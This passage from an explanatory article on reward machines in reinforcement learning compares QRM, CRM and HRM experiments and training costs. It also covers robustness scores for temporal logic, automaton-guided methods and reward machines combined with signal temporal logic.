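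In a second experiment, Toro Icarte and his coauthors removed unnecessary ordering from the tasks. To make a bed, for instance, the agent needs grass and a plank but can get them in either order. The optimal reward rose by 8%, because a sketch must fix one order and can force the agent to take a longer route. This gain came from the task description rather than the learning algorithm, so any language that leaves the order open allows the same improvement.

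The 2018 reward machine paper tested QRM on three domains:

- In the office grid, with four tasks and 30 runs, QRM quickly learned optimal policies. The option-based methods converged to worse ones, and Q-learning on the cross-product did not find an optimal policy within the 50,000 training steps.
- On ten random Minecraft-like maps, with ten tasks and three runs per map, QRM again beat all three rivals.
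- In the water world, the agent is a ball that must touch other moving balls in a prescribed order. Positions and speeds are continuous, so all methods used neural networks. QRM had no guarantee of reaching an optimal policy here, but it still clearly outperformed the others.

These results used discounted reward as the measure, which can make small differences look large. In the journal paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a policy that takes 104 steps where the best one takes 100. It scores 0.66 of the optimum with γ = 0.9 and 0.41 with γ = 0.8, but 0.96 by average reward per step. They switched to average reward per step for their later experiments. HRM still converged to worse policies than CRM in the office environment and on most other tests, though it often learned faster at first.

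The largest difference was in Half-Cheetah, the simulated running robot. In the first task it had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points as often as possible. CRM averaged 9 laps by the end of training and HRM about 6. CRM learned to slow down before each turning point, while HRM ran at full speed up to each point and overshot it. The standard algorithm on the cross-product did no better than random behaviour, even after 30 million steps and more than three days of computation.

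The researchers designed the second task to favor HRM. The robot had to run past four markers to a fifth, F, and received a large reward only there. HRM, which gives a bonus at every marker, learned to reach F in under 90 steps. CRM took 120 steps in some runs and was unreliable. CRM's extra updates help when a step that earns nothing in the current machine state would have earned something in another. On this track the robot cannot reach F without passing the other markers first, so the extra updates do not help the robot find the reward any earlier.

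Both methods need more computation per step, since CRM makes one update for each machine state and HRM makes one for each option. The journal paper reports these average training times:

| Experiment | Q-learning, DQN or similar on the cross-product | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
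| Minecraft-like grid, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water world, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| Half-Cheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Half-Cheetah, run to F | 7.1 hours | 7.4 hours | 5.7 hours |

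With ten tasks on the Minecraft-like grid, CRM took about 38 times as long as Q-learning. The extra computing time is worthwhile when real steps are slow or expensive, as on a physical robot. It is a bigger drawback in a fast simulator, where a simpler method could use the same time to gather more experience. Running the updates in parallel reduces the difference.

### Where the advantage comes from

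Ordinary Q-learning on the cross-product has the same guarantee of an optimal policy as QRM and CRM, under the same conditions. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that this baseline is equivalent to turning the reward machine into a HAM and solving it with the standard HAM algorithm. That HAM leaves every action open to the agent, so it excludes no policy. A hierarchical method can therefore have the same guarantee as QRM if it doesn't restrict the agent.

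Nor does using a reward machine ensure an optimal policy, as HRM shows. The methods differ in how many updates they make and in what each update aims for:

| Method | Updates per real step | What each update aims for | Optimal in the tabular case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning on the cross-product | One | Reward for the whole task | Yes |
| HRM | One per option, plus one for the higher-level policy when an option ends | Mainly the next machine state | Not always |
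| QRM and CRM | One per machine state | Reward for the whole task | Yes |

QRM and CRM learn faster than Q-learning because they make more updates from each step. They find better policies than HRM because each update takes the rest of the task into account. Researchers had already used options to learn several policies from the same experience, as the 2018 paper acknowledges. Reward machines add a way to look up the rewards and next machine states needed for the extra updates.

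### Tasks the agent has not trained on

QRM and CRM learn values for the machine states they train on. A new reward machine has new states, so the agent has to learn again, even if the new task only rearranges familiar steps.

In the journal paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues contrasted this with hindsight experience replay, which relabels an experience as if the agent had been pursuing a different goal. The policy it trains takes the goal as an input and can attempt goals it has never trained on. Toro Icarte and colleagues conceded that they did not know how to do the same for unseen reward machines.

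Toro Icarte also co-wrote *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021), which trained a policy that takes a linear temporal logic (LTL) formula and the environment's state as input. The policy could follow formulas it had not seen in training, including larger ones, from sets of up to 10³⁹ possible tasks. Because it receives the whole remaining formula, it can plan beyond the next subgoal. This matters when, for instance, doors lock behind the agent and only one of two rooms contains everything it needs.

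Later researchers did the same with deterministic finite automata (DFAs). *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a neural network to encode combinations of DFAs as vectors, which a policy takes as input. After pre-training on a varied family of automata, the policy generalized to classes of tasks it had not seen. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a method for learning embeddings that provably allow an optimal policy across tasks. These results cover much of what the journal paper left open, but only for DFAs, which, unlike reward machines, cannot give different amounts of reward.

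In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the reward machine, the code that detects events and a short description of each machine state. The policy takes a numerical encoding of the current state's description as input, so it can treat "pick up a blue key" much like "pick up a red key". After training on two tasks, their agent solved a third task from the same domain, built from familiar subgoals, without further training.

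However, this policy doesn't receive the rest of the reward machine, so it may repeat the mistake with the near coffee machine. If the description is only "get coffee", the agent can't tell whether the office or the mail room comes next, and the best coffee machine may depend on that. It would help if the language model included the next stop in the description.

Other recent systems transfer knowledge about rewards but still train a new policy for each task. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li and colleagues first train value functions that estimate how close the agent is to making each event true or false, which takes ten functions for five events. The agent combines them into shaping rewards for any new reward machine over those events. In a robot simulation with drawers and boxes, it learned to lift the red box only when given these rewards. Li and colleagues leave performing new tasks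 without further training to future work. They also point to a method by Nangue Tasse and colleagues that can combine existing policies for new reward machines, but only if a small, known set of goal states covers all the tasks.

In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write the reward machine and a vision-language model to detect its events in images. Because the detector makes mistakes, the agent tracks a probability for each machine state instead of assuming that it knows the current one. The same labelled images can serve many tasks, but each task still needs its own policy learning.

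## Comparison with Li, Vasile and Belta and with automaton-based methods

Xiao Li and Calin Belta, roboticists at Boston University, worked with several co-authors on rewards that measure how close a robot comes to satisfying a temporal-logic formula. The temporal-logic rewards discussed so far depend instead on whether the formula is true or false. Toro Icarte's papers repeatedly cite the 2017 conference version of *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) as an earlier approach.

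### A score for a whole trajectory

Li and his co-authors designed a language called truncated LTL. Its basic statements are inequalities of the form f(s) < c, where f is a function of the environment state and c is a number, such as "the distance to the goal is below 0.2". Designers combine these statements with the usual connectives and temporal operators into formulas that apply to finite trajectories of any length.

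The best-known alternative was signal temporal logic (STL), which also uses inequalities but requires a time limit on every temporal operator. In Li and colleagues' example, a robot has to put a beer in the fridge. With STL, the designer would have to set a deadline for each part of the task, and a badly chosen one could make the task impossible for the robot's hardware.

Every formula has a robustness degree, a number that is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The main rules are:

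- f(s) < c scores c − f(s).
- "Not φ" scores minus the score of φ.
- "φ and ψ" scores the smaller of the two scores, and "φ or ψ" the larger.
- "Eventually φ" scores the largest value that φ reaches at any step, and "always φ" the smallest.

For the formula "eventually s is below 10", a trajectory in which s is 11 and then 5 scores 10 − 11 = −1 at the first step and 10 − 5 = 5 at the second. The trajectory satisfies the formula with a margin equal to the larger score, 5.

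Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, work through a conjunction, "eventually s is above 5 and below 10", for the values 11, 6 and 7:

| s | Score of "below 10" | Score of "above 5" | Smaller score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | −1 | 6 | −1 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The largest number in the last column is 2, so the trajectory scores 2. Both 6 and 7 lie inside the interval, but 7 scores higher because it is farther from the nearest edge.

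The agent receives this score once, at the end of the episode, because it depends on the whole trajectory. The learning algorithm runs a batch of trajectories and shifts the policy towards those with high scores. It gets no information about which part of the formula a trajectory failed. The 2016 paper uses no automaton and mentions automata only in discussing related and future work.

### Experiments with a simulated arm and a toaster

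Li and colleagues first tested the score on a simulated arm with three joints that moved in a plane. In one task, the tip of the arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles:

◇□(d < 0.2) ∧ □(d₁ > r₁ ∧ d₂ > r₂)

Here d is the distance to the goal, d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the obstacles, and r₁ and r₂ are the obstacles' radii. In a harder task, the tip had to visit three goals in a fixed order, without returning to any of them, while avoiding three obstacles.

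They compared the robustness score with two handwritten rewards. One gave fixed amounts, such as 5 for reaching the goal and −2 for touching an obstacle. The other was a weighted sum of distances, with weights chosen by a grid search. They ran training four times with each reward on each task. On the easier task, the weighted sum did about as well as the robustness score. On the harder task, the robustness score did much better than either handwritten reward, and the fixed amounts produced no useful policy because the arm received them too rarely.

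Li and colleagues judged all the policies by robustness, which favours the agent trained on it. They argued that only this measure had a clear meaning, since a positive score guarantees that the arm has done the task.

They then trained a Baxter robot to put a piece of bread in a toaster. The formula required the gripper to avoid the table and the toaster, reach the slot, stay closed until it got there and stay open afterwards. After 80 training rounds of 10 trajectories each, the robot succeeded in all 10 test trials. With a handwritten reward, it failed to learn the task because it never worked out when to open the gripper. That reward had three weights, which the researchers tuned by hand because an exhaustive search on a physical robot would have taken too long. The experiment shows that the score can save tuning, but a different handwritten reward might also have worked.

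The score also needs some tuning. The score of an "and" is the smallest of its parts' scores, so the agent works on whichever requirement it currently meets worst. If one requirement is measured in metres and another on the gripper's scale from 0 to 100, the agent may put all its effort into one of them. Li and colleagues rescaled the scores by hand to prevent this.

Minima and maxima also cause trouble for gradient-based algorithms, because the step that determines the score can change abruptly. In their 2017 policy search paper, Li and colleagues replace the maximum of x₁, …, xₙ with (1/β) log(exp(βx₁) + … + exp(βxₙ)), and treat the minimum similarly. For the values −1, 1 and 2 in the table above, this gives about 2.35 with β = 1 and 2.00 with β = 10. A larger β makes the approximation more accurate but less smooth.

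### The same group's automaton methods

Because a single score at the end of an episode gives the agent little guidance in a long task, Li, Ma and Belta (2017) added an automaton in *Automata-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Skill Composition*. They removed "always" from the language so they could translate each formula into a finite automaton, and they paired each environment state with an automaton state. The agent earns a reward of 1 when it meets the condition for leaving its current automaton state, and 0 otherwise.

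This is effectively a simple reward machine, though it isn't called one, and it appeared about eight months before the 2018 reward machine paper. However, the designer cannot change the rule that sets its rewards, and that rule can favour detours. Suppose the task is to visit a and b in any order, and one nearby cell counts as both. Going there completes the task in one transition and earns 1. Visiting a and b in separate cells earns 1 twice, so the agent may prefer the longer route.

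The 2017 method also reuses what the agent has learned. Given value functions for two formulas, Li and colleagues estimate the value function for their conjunction by adding the two functions and subtracting a correction for steps that make progress on both formulas. They then refine the estimate with stored experience, which requires little or no new interaction with the environment.

*Automata Guided Reinforcement Learning With Demonstrations* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2018) replaced the rewards of 0 and 1 with a robustness score at every step. The score measures how close the agent is to leaving its current automaton state. In the paper's example, s is a position on a line, a is the region between 3 and 5, b is the region between 8 and 10, and the agent must visit both regions. At s = 6, the score for a is −1 and the score for b is −2. An agent that has visited neither region receives the larger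 score, −1, while one that has visited a receives −2 because only b remains.

Each automaton state thus has its own reward function over continuous positions, as in a full reward machine. Li and colleagues noted the similarity, describing a reward machine as in effect a finite automaton. They objected that the user has to design it by hand, whereas their method generates the automaton from a formula. Camacho and colleagues removed that difference a year later with their translations.

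The graded reward can also discourage the agent from finishing. Suppose it must visit a and then a more distant region between 18 and 20. At s = 5, on the edge of a, the score is 0, and the agent can wait there without losing points. If it enters a, the next region becomes the target, and the agent loses dozens of points on the way there. Without an extra reward for finishing, waiting is better. The reward shaping in the 2022 reward machine paper avoids this problem because it preserves the optimal policies. Li and colleagues also trained on 50 human demonstrations per task in their robot experiments, which pushed the policy towards finishing. The resulting policies worked on a real Baxter arm without further training.

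### Toro Icarte's claims about these methods

In the 2018 paper on LPOPL, Toro Icarte and colleagues say that Li, Vasile and Belta's method guides the search for a policy by measuring how far a formula is from being satisfied. They say the method does not use the formula's structure to split up the problem, so they expect LPOPL to outperform it, but they did not test this.

The description is accurate for the 2016 paper, where the minima and maxima follow the structure of the formula but the learner receives only the final number. It does not fit the group's November 2017 automaton paper, which splits tasks by automaton state and combines the solutions.

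The prediction is plausible for the grids on which LPOPL was tested, where events are simply true or false, but less certain for a robot arm. LPOPL gives a reward only for completing a formula, and the arm in the harder task learned nothing useful from the rewards it seldom received. CRM had similar trouble with the Half-Cheetah task of running to the last marker. A graded score might work better in such cases.

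In the 2018 reward machine paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues count Li, Vasile and Belta's method among the LTL methods that reward only completed tasks. That description does not fit the method's robustness score. A robot arm that misses its goal by a centimetre scores higher than one that misses by a metre, and an arm that succeeds with a wide margin scores higher still. However, the score gives the designer no direct way to set reward amounts, such as 10 for coffee and 3 for mail.

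### Whether a reward machine can reproduce the score

Neither group compared the expressive power of reward machines with that of robustness scores, but a short argument shows how they differ.

If the inequalities in a formula can take only finitely many values, a reward machine can reproduce the score. Suppose s is a whole number from 0 to 20 and the formula is "eventually s is below 10". The machine needs 21 states, one for each possible value of the best score so far. It also needs an event that marks the end of the episode, when it outputs the best score as the reward. Longer formulas also have finitely many possible scores, because minima and maxima only select among existing values. For each possible score v, a DFA can check whether the trajectory scores at least v. The reward machine runs these DFAs in parallel, although it may need a very large number of states.

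With continuous values, no finite machine can do this, because it cannot store the best score so far. Suppose a machine with m states could. Take m + 1 trajectories that start at different values of s below 10 and then all move to 20. At least two of them must leave the machine in the same state. Say they started at 4 and 7. There are two ways the episode could continue:

- If s stays at 20, the final scores should be 6 and 3, so the total rewards should differ by 3.
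- If s drops to 0, both final scores should be 10, so the totals should be equal.

From this point on, the machine gives both trajectories the same rewards, so the difference between their totals is already fixed. It cannot be both 3 and 0, even if the machine spreads the reward over the episode.

The limit matters little in practice, because a machine that rounds the values can approximate the score as closely as the designer likes over a bounded range. A machine that stores a number in a variable, like the one Donnelly and colleagues built, could reproduce this example exactly.

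Reward machines have an advantage in the other direction. They can track whether a count is even, but truncated LTL, like LTLf, cannot.

### Rewarding acceptance

In the 2022 journal paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a common recipe for using LTL in reinforcement learning. The designer translates the formula into a finite-state machine, rewards the agent when the machine reaches an accepting state, and trains the agent with a standard algorithm on the cross-product of the environment and the machine. The journal paper cites a 2018 paper by Hasanbeig and colleagues among the earlier work on LTL in reinforcement learning.

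*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applies the approach to goals over infinite sequences. Its Büchi automaton accepts a sequence if it passes through accepting states infinitely often. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts later rewards by γ_B. Every other state gives no reward and discounts later rewards by γ, which is much closer to 1.

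Suppose γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. A path that starts in an accepting state and returns to one every 10 steps forever earns about 0.99, while a path that visits accepting states only five times earns at most 0.05. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that as both discount factors approach 1, with γ approaching 1 faster, the value of a policy approaches the probability that it satisfies the formula.

An ordinary reward machine cannot quite do this because it has a single discount factor. The agent also chooses some of the Büchi automaton's jumps, as a guess about how the rest of the sequence will go.

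Toro Icarte and colleagues present two features of reward machines that go beyond the common approach. One is that a machine state can output a whole reward function. They note that De Giacomo and colleagues (2020) also studied reward machines, with outputs attached either to states or to transitions, but those machines output only numbers. The difference matters for rewards like the graded one used by Li, Ma and Belta, which varies with both the automaton state and the robot's exact position. Their method appeared two months after the first reward machine paper.

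The other feature is that QRM and CRM update the values for every machine state after each step. Bozkurt and colleagues' method updates only the current pair of environment state and automaton state. Their automaton would allow the extra updates, which require only the transition rules, the rewards and the event labels. A designer could therefore add them to the learning algorithm without changing the formula or the automaton.

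### Reward machines with signal temporal logic

Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) combine the two approaches in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, using STL formulas to define the events that move a reward machine from one state to another. The machine outputs ordinary rewards. Several machines can run in parallel, and the agent then receives a weighted sum of their rewards. They argue that translating whole formulas into automata often produces large machines that obscure the original task.

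An STL formula may refer to steps that have not happened yet, so its robustness is not always known during an episode. The software instead calculates lower and upper bounds on the robustness. For example, an event can occur when the lower bound rises above a threshold.

Their clearest example uses a cart that balances a pole. The cart must go to region A on the left, then to region B on the right, and stay there. It earns 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A, and 10 per step in B. Some agents learned to stay on the left and collect 2 per step. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues therefore added a second machine that ends the episode when this formula becomes true:

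◇[100,200] □[0,300] (x < 0)

It means the cart stays on the left for 300 steps, starting at some point between steps 100 and 200. Without the second machine, some of the 10 training runs levelled off at a total reward of around 800. With it, all 10 reached about 3,000.

An ordinary reward machine that receives only the event "x < 0" would need more than 400 states to detect this, because the formula cannot become true before step 400. The STL version is much shorter, but it moves the count into the event detector. An agent that sees only the cart, the pole and the machine state cannot tell whether the episode is about to end, so the process is no longer Markovian. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues recommend short time windows for events and suggest adding the robustness values to the agent's observations.

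In another experiment, an agent had to pick up a key and open a door on grids of increasing size. The researchers compared their method with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, over five training runs each. On the largest grid, 12 by 12, their agents averaged a reward of 0.98 and took 27 steps, while plain PPO averaged 0.20 and took 926. Both averaged 0.97 on the 7 by 7 grid, but plain PPO averaged only 0.18 on the 6 by 6 grid, which suggests that its results varied a lot between runs.

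This experiment does not show that STL helped. An ordinary reward machine with the events "has key" and "door open" could describe the same task, and the researchers did not test one. They also trained their own agents with PPO, which learns only from the current policy's experience and so cannot use CRM's extra updates.
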